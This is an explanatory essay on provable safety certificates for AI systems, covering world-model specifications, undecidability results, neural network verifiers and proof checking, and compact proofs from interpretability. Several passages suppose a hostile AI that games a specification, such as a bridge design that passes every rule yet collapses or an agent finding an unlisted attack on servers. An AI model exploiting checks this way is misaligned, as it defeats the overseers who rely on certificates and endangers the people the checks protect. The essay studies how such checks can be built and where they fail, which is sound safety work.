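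A high level for one component does not make up for a low level in another. A level 9 proof with a level 1 world model would establish with certainty only what a black-box simulator predicts, and that prediction could be wrong. The claims about robustness, training, test scores and identity avoid this problem because their truth does not depend on the rest of the world. This arguably puts them at level 5 for the world model without anyone having to build one.

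A certificate for the harm claim would prove that the AI will cause no break-in if the world works as the world model describes. By a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps means that the real system is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof does not supply ε, which has to be estimated by observing the world. An attacker who looks for places where the model is wrong may also make errors much more frequent than they were when ε was estimated.

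The paper's examples differ enormously in how much the world model must cover. One is an AI that translates programs from one language to another. The specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain security flaws, and the world model consists of limits on the inputs and on what an attacker can do. Programmers already know how to write much of this down. Another example is an AI that diagnoses diseases, for which the world model is "a model of the human body" plus a model of environmental factors.

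Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid some of these problems, but checking it requires a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. Another option is to substitute something easier to measure, such as, for break-ins, a list of known attack methods that the agent must never use. But substitutes tend to fail when a capable system works hard to reach its goal within the rules, and the agent might find an attack that isn't on the list.

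A safety claim is sometimes easier to state exactly for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, but "the car does not hit anyone" can be stated in terms of positions and speeds. An agent that works on the open internet has no equally simple measure of safety.

### What the world model would have to contain

Biology has no complete set of rules for calculating whether a new virus would make people ill. One could in principle simulate the virus in a human body, but in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered only 20 minutes in the life of a single, especially simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the simulation might have to cover years.

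Even with a perfect set of rules, a proof would need data about the starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a piece of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), and people still had to correct errors in it by hand. A guarantee about how a person will react to a chatbot's answer would seem to need much more data, and the developer doesn't know who the person is.

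Safety claims about a model's effects on society often rely on unclear concepts, such as misinformation. If a chatbot finds a genuine photograph for a user, whether it has spread misinformation depends on what the user later does with the photograph. Posting it with the wrong date, for example, can mislead people.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of modelling people. The world model can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier then has to prove safety in every case. This is sound, but if one possibility is that the user turns an answer into a weapon, the verifier will reject many useful answers.

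They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a verifier needs to understand every server the agent might reach, while an attacker needs to understand only one well enough to break into it. Their better argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine them.

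The problem remains even when everything involved is software. Suppose an old version of the database program MySQL has an undiscovered flaw, and an agent triggers it by sending a series of permitted requests that each look harmless, crashing a server on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need the code of every system the agent might contact and a definition of damage for each one. Proving that the agent's own software resists attack is much easier, because the developer has the code and knows what it is supposed to do.

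A specification could avoid all this by forbidding the agent to contact any other computer. That rule is easy to state and prevents break-ins over the network, but it also prevents most of the work people want agents to do.

### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro accepts many of these points but thinks they apply to a more ambitious project than his. He wants engineers to design systems to be provably safe from the start, beginning with infrastructure. He doesn't propose to prove that an arbitrary piece of DNA or neural network is harmless.

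"This DNA synthesis machine makes only signed sequences" is a claim exact enough to prove. A government body or a committee of experts could approve sequences and sign them digitally, and the machine would make nothing without a valid signature. The claim is about files and a device, so nobody has to simulate a human body to prove it. People still decide which sequences are dangerous, and they can be wrong, but a criminal can't get round their decision by reprogramming the machine.

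Tegmark and Omohundro had already suggested a similar order of work. They would first protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. They also list software problems that are hard to solve but easy to specify, such as proving that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Even this specification has a gap, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. A proof would still rule out a large class of attacks.

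Omohundro also points out that one can prove things about a physical system without simulating it. The total energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays the same, so one can calculate the farthest the weight will ever move. Engineers routinely rely on simplified laws like this. But the method needs a simple law, and nobody has found one that limits what a hospital or a stock market can do.

Omohundro's other example is bridges. Mechanical engineers have detailed rules for building them, and an AI could supply a proof that its design follows every rule. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. But the rules are written for designers who want the bridge to stay up. A hostile AI could look for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses, and the certificate would correctly prove that the design follows the rules without showing that the bridge is safe. Omohundro agrees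 that current engineering practice is not good enough against such an opponent, so he wants specifications that cover everything an attacker of a given kind could do. That may be realistic for a login system, but for a bridge it means predicting every possible form of sabotage.

### Rice's theorem and three recent papers

Some researchers argue that safety certificates are impossible even when the specification is perfectly clear. Their arguments build on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

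No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do a given forbidden thing. Take any program P and build a new one that simulates P without carrying out its actions, then does the forbidden thing if P stops. The new program is safe exactly when P never stops. A procedure that could check every program for safety could therefore also tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. In 1953 Henry Rice proved the general version. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines.

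Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to a gatekeeper that approves programs written by an AI. There are three main assumptions:

- The AI can write any program, with no fixed limit on time or memory.
- The rules are about what the program visibly does.
- Every approval must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

Under these assumptions, a gatekeeper can eventually detect any unsafe program by running it until it breaks the rule. But no sound set of rules can approve every safe program. Pérez-Acle's example is a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. If someone proves the conjecture, the program can have a certificate.

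A time limit makes it decidable whether a program is safe, but for some programs, a checker that is never wrong must do about as much work as running the program for the full time. Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle tried 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6% of those with a known answer were unsafe. A test run of 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones.

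*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no method of checking AI models can be sound (it never approves a bad model), complete (it never rejects a good one) and fast. A method can have any two of these properties. For example, one that approves every model is fast and complete. Agarwal assumes that the method must handle a very broad class of neural networks, and that good behaviour depends on all possible inputs, in the sense that for any finite set of test inputs, some good model and some bad model give the same outputs.

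Part of the proof also assumes that the checker learns about a model only by trying inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a model that has a single weight θ and outputs 1 if the input, a number between 0 and 1, is larger than θ. The model counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so an auditor who never tries such an input can't tell them apart. But an auditor with the weights can read θ directly, and so can the developer who writes the certificate. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt audits that only try inputs. The paper's more relevant objection to proofs based on the weights is that checking even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

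Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no procedure can determine, for every AI that can run any program and rewrite itself, whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. The proof assumes that the rule by which the AI rewrites itself turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. The paper concedes that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle by going through all its states, although this may take impossibly long. The proof is less of a problem for certificates because a developer can freeze each version and supply a new certificate for it. Gumbau Mezquita describes proof-carrying code in much the same way, and counts the waiting time as a drawback.

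### Why one program can still have a proof

These results mean that no single method gets every program right, but a particular program can still have a proof. No method can check every program in the Alpha's language if memory and time are unlimited, yet a program that loads the number 7 and stops is obviously safe, and the packet filters from 1996 had short proofs.

Proof-carrying code gives up completeness, because the consumer rejects even a safe program if it arrives without a proof. The producer then has to find a proof or rewrite the program. Pérez-Acle lists the scheme among the mechanisms that work, but says it excludes infinitely many safe programs. This hardly matters to a buyer who needs one good model. Omohundro gives the same answer to objections based on Turing's result, arguing that nobody needs to verify all software if engineers write theirs with a proof in mind.

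Commercial language models are also simpler than the theorems require. Agarwal notes that a model with a fixed maximum input length and limited numerical precision can't, strictly speaking, run arbitrary programs, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. An agent that writes and runs its own code comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, but limiting its running time and memory makes questions about its behavior decidable again.

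This is somewhat beside the point for the harm claim. Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm", so the theorem applies only after somebody has solved the specification problem. Robustness is easy to write as a formula but hard to prove, because training does not shape the weights to make a proof easier. A programmer can rewrite a filter to simplify its proof, but nobody can rework a trillion weights by hand.

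## Proofs about what a neural network computes

The robustness claim about the road-sign network covers too many altered pictures to run through the network one at a time. The usual methods run the calculation on all of them at once, using ranges or formulas in place of single numbers. A network with two units is enough to show how this works and what the certificates contain.

### Three proofs about a two-unit network

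The network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. Its output is

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit is on if the number going into its ReLU is positive, and off otherwise. The developer wants to certify an upper limit on y. In the road-sign network, y might be the score for "yield" minus the score for "stop", and a proof that it stays below zero would rule out that mistake.

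The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too high, because interval arithmetic does not account for both units using the same x2. One unit reaches 2 only if x2 is 1 and the other only if x2 is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once.

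Straight lines keep track of x2. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 2)/2, which joins the two ends of its graph. If the line replaces each ReLU,

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which is why the limit is lower.

Splitting into cases gives the exact maximum. If both units are on, y = 2x1. If only one is on, y is either x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and if both are off, y = 0. None of these can exceed 2, and y equals 2 whenever x1 = 1, so 2 is the smallest possible upper bound.

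| Method | Result | What the producer sends | What the checker does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | y ≤ 4 | Only the claim | Repeats the arithmetic, which takes about as long as running the network twice |
| Lines | y ≤ 3 | The slope and height of each line | Confirms that each line is valid, adds the lines together and finds the largest value of the sum |
| Cases | y ≤ 2 | The list of cases, with a few multipliers for each | Confirms that the list is complete and that the multipliers give the claimed limit in each case |

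The checker can confirm that a line is valid by comparing it with the ReLU at just the two ends of the range, because a ReLU's graph bends only upwards.

The checker uses the multipliers to combine known inequalities. When both units are on, it multiplies x1 ≤ 1 by 2 and gets 2x1 ≤ 2. When only the unit for x1 + x2 is on, it adds x1 ≤ 1 to x2 ≤ 1 and gets x1 + x2 ≤ 2. Within each case everything is linear (a sum of fixed multiples of the inputs), so Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist for any true limit. The checker needs only multiplication and addition to verify the multipliers, although finding them requires a search.

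The producer can also reduce the number of cases to three. If the unit for x1 + x2 is off, y equals the output of the other unit, which interval arithmetic already limits to 2. The proof therefore needs to split the other unit only when the unit for x1 + x2 is on. Reductions like this matter a great deal in larger networks, because each extra unit can double the number of cases.

### How verifiers scale this up

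A verifier is a program that searches for a proof of a claim about what a neural network computes, or for an input that breaks the claim. The most successful verifier is α,β-CROWN. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it computes linear bounds on the network's output for a whole box of inputs, and if those bounds do not settle the claim, it splits the box and tries again on each part.

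Suppose the verifier cuts the two-unit network's box at x1 = 0. In the half where x1 is negative, the inputs to the ReLUs lie between −2 and 1, and the new lines give y ≤ 4/3. In the other half, the inputs lie between −1 and 2, which gives y ≤ 8/3. This cut lowers the overall limit from 3 to 8/3, because a line fits a ReLU more closely over a shorter range. If the claim is that y ≤ 2.1, the verifier can discard the half with negative x1 and keep cutting the other one. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of these smaller boxes at once.

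The program can also split a problem into cases where a unit is either on or off. The α in its name refers to slopes it adjusts to get the best limit, and the β refers to multipliers that account for whether a unit is on or off in the current case. The 2025 version added a way to clip off parts of a box that already satisfy the claim, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

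Marabou, another verifier, looks for a counterexample. It writes the network and the opposite of the claim (here, y > 2.1) as equations and inequalities, leaving out the requirement that each ReLU is either on or off. Linear programming then determines whether any values satisfy them. If none do, the claim is true. If some do but break the rule for a ReLU, Marabou solves two new problems, one with that ReLU on and one with it off. The claim holds if every branch ends in a contradiction.

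Both methods can take too long to be practical on a large network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that this is why tools for large networks usually use incomplete methods, which never approve a false claim but fail to prove some true ones.

### The largest networks so far

Researchers have held a yearly contest for neural network verification tools since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 time-limited problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the claim in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and otherwise used linear bounds without splitting problems into cases, proved only 544.

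The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million weights. The 18 problems about it ranged from changes to a single pixel to small changes across the whole picture. α,β-CROWN's total score was so high that it must have earned points on every group of problems in the main track. It therefore settled at least some of the VGG-16 problems, although it may have done so only by finding counterexamples.

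The number of weights is only part of the difficulty. Some of the image generators in the contest have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs, so there are few directions in which to split the box. The contest's two picture-classifying transformers have at most 76,000 weights, but they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and lines describe these products less well than they describe a ReLU. Transformers are also the design behind language models. To make the transformer problems manageable, the contributors cut the models down to two or three layers, replaced one standard component with a simpler one, and allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of the full range.

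In one group of language problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units sorts the lists, for example into questions that ask whether the user is talking to a machine and questions that don't. The contributors rephrased each sentence in many ways and found the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. This claim is exact, but it applies only to the box. Another rephrasing may fall outside it, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

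The set of possible inputs makes a whole language model hard to verify. Small changes to a picture are easy to describe as a box, but text comes in separate words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 sequences of length ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that verification is practical only if the permitted texts follow a pattern that a prover can handle as a whole, such as a simple grammar. It also rejects limiting how much the output can change when the input changes a little. Such limits get looser with every layer, and a model with strict limits could not switch its attention sharply from one word to another, as it must to follow exact procedures.

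Developers can make proofs easier by using training methods that reward provable robustness, as was done for six networks in the contest. One of the six sorts small photographs into ten categories. It labels 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% that the label is correct and stays correct if each pixel changes by up to 2/255. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels only 57.2% correctly, with a proof for 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 95% of the same pictures correctly, so the developer gives up a lot of accuracy for the proofs. α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 claims about the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim.

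None of these results comes with a certificate. When a tool reports that a claim holds, the organisers generally have to accept the answer unless another tool finds a counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a required counterexample; α,β-CROWN gave one. One tool, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports that the claim holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound, yet the organisers counted only two of its answers as wrong. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal.

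### Verifiers that write proofs

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) made Marabou record its reasoning in a form that a separate program can check. The record is a tree in which each fork separates the cases where a unit is on and off, and each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. The tree also contains lemmas, which are limits that Marabou derived along the way. For instance, if a unit's output is at most 5, the input to its ReLU is also at most 5. The checker confirms that each fork covers both cases, that each lemma follows from a short list of agreed rules, and that the multipliers at the end of each branch give a contradiction.

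The tests used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 weights. Marabou proved 113 claims, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million branch ends in total. The checker rejected 77 of these branch ends, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. A slower but more exact solver then showed that all 77 cases were impossible, taking less than 20 seconds for each. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than finding them.

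The proofs were also very large. In later tests with 16 gigabytes of memory, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that most of the lemmas were not used in the final contradictions and could be deleted. The table gives averages for one of their methods, with proof size measured in lists of multipliers.

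| Network | Units | Lists before | Lists after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Sentence classifier | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 0.96 |
| Safety monitors for control systems | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 | 7.8 |
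| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 |

Each list has one number for every equation that describes the network, or roughly 600 for ACAS Xu. An average ACAS Xu proof could contain up to about 180 million numbers before the reduction and 32 million after it, although many would be zero. Both figures are far larger than the number of weights in the network. For the digit classifier, which has about 575,000 weights, the original search took 21 minutes, checking a full-size proof took 27 minutes, and checking a reduced proof took about four and a half minutes.

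These proofs are already much larger than those for the packet filters, which were a few hundred bytes, mostly because of splitting. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units. Writing proofs also slows progress because the verifier must be able to justify every shortcut it takes. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) says that proof production works with only some of the tool's features.

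The original checker for Marabou's proofs is a C++ program that nobody has proved correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a version rewritten in Imandra, a language for both running programs and proving things about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot affect its results, but it is much slower. On 90 proofs about robot navigation, it took about 106 seconds, against about 0.05 seconds for the C++ version. Desmartin and colleagues left the full proof of soundness for later.

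*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, introduces a proof format that several verifiers can use. Each proof is a tree that branches on whether units are on or off, and the checker has to work out that each branch is impossible. This makes proofs more compact but gives the checker more work. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with more than 20,000 for a typical verifier, and Duong and colleagues proved its method correct. In tests on 400 problems about 16 networks with up to several thousand units and millions of weights, it was much faster than earlier checkers. These seem to be among the largest networks with separately checkable proofs of this kind.

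### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A verifier splits units without knowing what they do. A person who knows how a network gets its answers may be able to write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers, each with fewer than 10,000 weights, to read a few numbers and report the largest. They then proved lower limits on how often the model is right across all possible inputs. (This is closer to a test-score claim than to robustness, but with every possible question on the test.)

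In the main version, the model reads four numbers between 0 and 63, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but no reasonable proof would be longer, and each additional input number would make it 64 times longer.

In a transformer, a mechanism called attention sets how much each position in the input contributes to the answer. These models use a simple method, giving larger numbers more attention and then copying whatever they attend to. They can give a wrong answer only if the smaller numbers together draw too much attention away from the largest.

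This gives a shorter proof. Suppose the largest number is 50. Instead of covering every set of other numbers that could appear with it, the proof covers only the sets that interfere most with the correct answer. If the model still answers 50 for those, it also answers 50 for all the sets that interfere less. Gross and colleagues showed that the proof need only consider combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last one in the input (where the model produces its answer) and one other. There are roughly 64^3, or 262,000, such combinations. The proven lower limit on accuracy is a little below the true accuracy, because the proof sometimes has to count an input as a failure when the model gets it right.

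Knowing more about the weights allows even shorter proofs. The table of attention between each pair of numbers has 4,096 entries, but most of it follows one pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number. A proof can describe this pattern briefly and treat everything else as noise. It must then assume that the noise always acts in the most harmful direction. Several tables of weights contribute to each answer, and the worst-case allowances for their noise add up, so the proof guarantees much less than the model achieves.

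Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the model, and a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. The length and strength of a proof can therefore be used to test whether an explanation of a network is right. Accumulating noise was the main obstacle, and there is no obvious reason for it to be smaller in larger models.

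In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their explanation of the networks led to a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while explanations from earlier research gave no useful guarantee. The speedup is modest for a task with only 14,400 possible inputs, and the explanation evidently missed something in more than half of the networks.

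*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with GPT-2, a real language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. Researchers often find that part of a model's attention behaves in a certain way on one input. The paper proves that such a finding also holds for all small changes to the numbers that represent that input inside the model. It does this for the first two of the model's twelve layers and for the second layer of a larger version of GPT-2. Proofs for the first layer took about a second per sample. The proofs cover what these early layers attend to, not what the model finally writes.

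### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025), which cites proof-carrying code as an inspiration, produces certificates for the same small GPT-2 model and for two much larger language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-3B (about 3 billion). A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, each of which adjusts the numbers it receives from the previous block. BlockCert makes a replacement for each block and certifies how closely the replacement matches the original.

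In all the BlockCert experiments, the replacement block has the same design as the original, with the weights copied across. The only difference is that a simple, explicit program carries out the calculation, which slightly changes the rounding errors. Andric calls this step extraction, which wrongly suggests that the replacement is easier for people to understand. The format would allow simplified replacements, but the paper doesn't test any.

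The certificate for a block records:

- the model, the block and the prompts used;
- the largest and the average difference between the outputs of the original and the replacement;
- the share of word fragments for which the difference is below a threshold, and a similar measure of how little the replacement affects the model's predictions;
- fingerprints of the files that contain the weights and other data.

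To check it, an outsider needs the weights. They load the files, compare the fingerprints, rerun the full measurement and confirm that the numbers match. This takes little compute only because the measurement is small. TinyLlama's standard set has four short prompts totalling 90 word fragments, and a harder set has ten prompts totalling 251.

On the harder set, a TinyLlama made entirely of replacement blocks predicted text almost exactly as well as the original. Since the weights are copies, this mainly shows that the copying worked. Andric says the certificates apply only to the prompts tested and describes them as empirical summaries that anyone can replay. They are more like a well-documented test report than the certificates in proof-carrying code.

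BlockCert includes one proof, written in Lean. It shows that if each replacement block is close to its original on every input, and no block can magnify a difference by more than a known factor, then the whole model with replacements is close to the original model. An error from an early block may grow in each later block, so the theorem multiplies the factors together. For the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric measured, the upper limits on these factors range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all 22 blocks are similar, the theorem allows an error in the first block to grow by a factor of more than 10^100. The largest difference Andric saw anywhere in the model was about 2.

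The theorem is correct but gives no useful information about TinyLlama. Its assumption about every input is also unproven, because the errors were measured only on the test prompts. A certificate can include a machine-checked theorem and still depend on tests of a few hundred tokens, so a buyer needs to know which parts of the certificate the proof covers.

### Small networks inside ordinary programs

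Proofs about small networks can still be valuable if the network is one part of a larger system. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, proposes languages in which programmers write ordinary code, include neural networks in it and prove that the whole program is safe. The proof has three parts:

1. The network has some property as a function from numbers to numbers.
2. The property still means the right thing after the program converts real quantities into the network's inputs, and its outputs back into real quantities.
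3. Any network with this property makes the whole program safe.

In Komendantskaya's example, a network controls the brakes of a car that follows another car. If the car is closing the gap at speed v and can brake at rate B, it needs a distance of v²/2B to match the other car's speed. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the distance is 10 metres. The claim to prove is that the network brakes at rate B or harder whenever the gap is longer than this distance. A verifier can try to prove this because the network has only two inputs. The equations of motion then show that the gap never reaches zero if the front car keeps a constant speed.

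The equations serve as the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for, and in this example they fit on one line. The conversion step matters because the network works with numbers between −1 and 1 instead of metres. If the code scales the distance wrongly, the car can crash even though the network meets its specification.

No single tool handles all three parts well. Marabou and α,β-CROWN can prove things about networks but not about programs, while proof assistants such as Rocq can reason about programs but are poor at large amounts of arithmetic. The Vehicle language connects the two kinds of tool. The programmer states the property once, and Vehicle translates it for Marabou and the proof assistant Agda. Vehicle supported only those two tools when Komendantskaya wrote, and proofs about moving objects would benefit from other systems that handle differential equations. Vehicle can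 also turn the property into a training goal, which makes a proof more likely to succeed, though a proof is still needed.

The method depends on finding a simple property of the network that makes the rest of the program safe. For a brake controller, this property is a limit on one output, but nobody has found a comparable property for an agent that writes code and sends requests over the internet.

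### Frontier models and AI provers

A model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times the size of the largest network in the 2026 contest and nearly two million times the size of the digit classifier whose proofs took minutes to check. It is also a transformer, and the contest's image-classifying transformers had only two or three layers.

| Work | Largest network | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
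| α,β-CROWN, in the 2026 contest | 138 million weights | Robustness to small changes in a picture, with no separate certificate |
| Duong and colleagues | Millions of weights | Similar limits on a network's outputs, with a proof for a separate checker |
| Gross and colleagues | Under 10,000 weights | A minimum accuracy over all inputs |
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | GPT-2 medium, about 350 million weights | How part of the second layer behaves near a few chosen inputs |
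| Andric | About 3 billion weights | That a copy matches the original on a few prompts |

AI systems now prove major open theorems in mathematics, with proof assistants checking some of the results, so they might also be able to close this gap. They have already made verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, took second place in the 2026 contest. It proved 1,947 claims, only 35 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which a much larger group developed over years of research. AI can also help prove that a checker is sound, as it did for Keel, and one such proof covers every network the checker handles.

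AI might not help as much with proofs about a particular model. A better prover can find a short proof sooner, but it can't shorten a proof that has to be long. A famous conjecture usually takes a sentence or two to state, and mathematicians often suspect that it is true for some general reason. A claim about a trained network includes all the weights in its statement, and it may be true only because many unrelated numbers happen to come out the right way. If so, even the shortest proof may be little better than a list of cases.

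AI is probably most promising for compact proofs, where the main difficulty is understanding the network. Gross and colleagues designed their proof strategies by hand for a very simple task. An AI that could work out the mechanisms in a large model and write the corresponding proofs would remove most of that labour, and could repeat the work whenever the developer released a new version. Success would still depend on how much of the model's behaviour comes from regular mechanisms and how much from noise. Nobody knows this for frontier models, but noise was already the main obstacle in a transformer that picks the largest of four numbers.

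An AI could also look for a different network that does the same job and is easier to prove things about. The networks trained for provable robustness show that this is possible on a small scale, but they can be much less accurate. A developer might accept that loss of accuracy in a brake controller or in a filter that screens requests to a larger model. It would be much harder to accept in a general-purpose model sold mainly on its ability.

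## How large certificates are and what checking them costs

The proofs about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks (ACAS Xu) were much larger than those about packet filters, mainly because of case splitting.

### Why the number of cases explodes

A verifier splits a problem when it can't determine from the range of inputs whether a unit is on or off. Splitting on n undecided units produces up to 2^n cases. That is up to 1,024 cases for 10 units, about a billion for 30, and about 2 × 10^90 for all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network.

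Actual proofs are much shorter than that. Marabou's 113 ACAS Xu proofs averaged about 13,000 branch ends, fewer than the 16,384 cases that 14 undecided units can produce. One reason is that many combinations never occur. In a network with two inputs and one layer of 30 units, a straight line across the square of possible inputs separates those that turn a given unit on from those that don't. Thirty lines cut the square into at most 466 pieces, each with one combination. The reduction is much smaller for a network that takes a 1,024-pixel picture, because it has 1,024 inputs.

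A proof can also avoid checking cases one by one when all of them can occur. If the output is the sum of 30 units that each depend on a different input, a proof can bound each unit separately and add the bounds. This takes about 30 short steps, even though all billion combinations of unit states are possible.

### Some true claims probably have no short proof

Some true robustness claims probably have no short proof. The reason comes from complexity theory, which studies how the difficulty of a problem grows with its size. A proof counts as short there if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, so a proof whose length grows as 2^n is not short.

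NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Does this network have an input that breaks the limit?" is such a question, because such an input is the certificate. The question is also NP-complete, meaning every other question in NP can be translated into it.

The translation is easiest to see for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. A clause might be "a or b or not c". The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true. For this clause it computes

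1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up the results for all m clauses. For each variable it then subtracts a penalty, a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. The output reaches m if the inputs solve the puzzle, and otherwise stays below m. The claim "the output is always below m" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

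Unless NP = coNP, some true claims about a network's robustness have no short proof in any language with a fast checker. If every such claim had a short proof, every puzzle without a solution would also have a short proof that it has none. NP would then equal coNP, the class of questions for which every "no" has a short certificate. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

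As with Rice's theorem, a particular network can still have a short proof.

Stronger results, in which verification time must grow exponentially, often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a proof that Lean has checked, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Results that rely on the hypothesis have lost their support, but the argument about NP and coNP doesn't use the hypothesis. An algorithm that takes less than exponential time can still be very slow. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than any exponential, but at n = 10,000 it is 2^100.

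### Leaving things out of a proof

Some proofs are long only because they repeat the same formulas. In one common step, B follows from A and "A implies B". A fully explicit proof spells out A and B every time it uses this step, even if A is a page long. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) point out in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that such a proof can be exponentially larger than one that omits whatever the context determines.

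The checker then has to reconstruct the missing parts. Twelf, the system in which Appel and colleagues wrote their proofs, uses about 5,000 lines of code to do this. This code may also fail on a valid proof, because no procedure can reconstruct the missing parts in every case.

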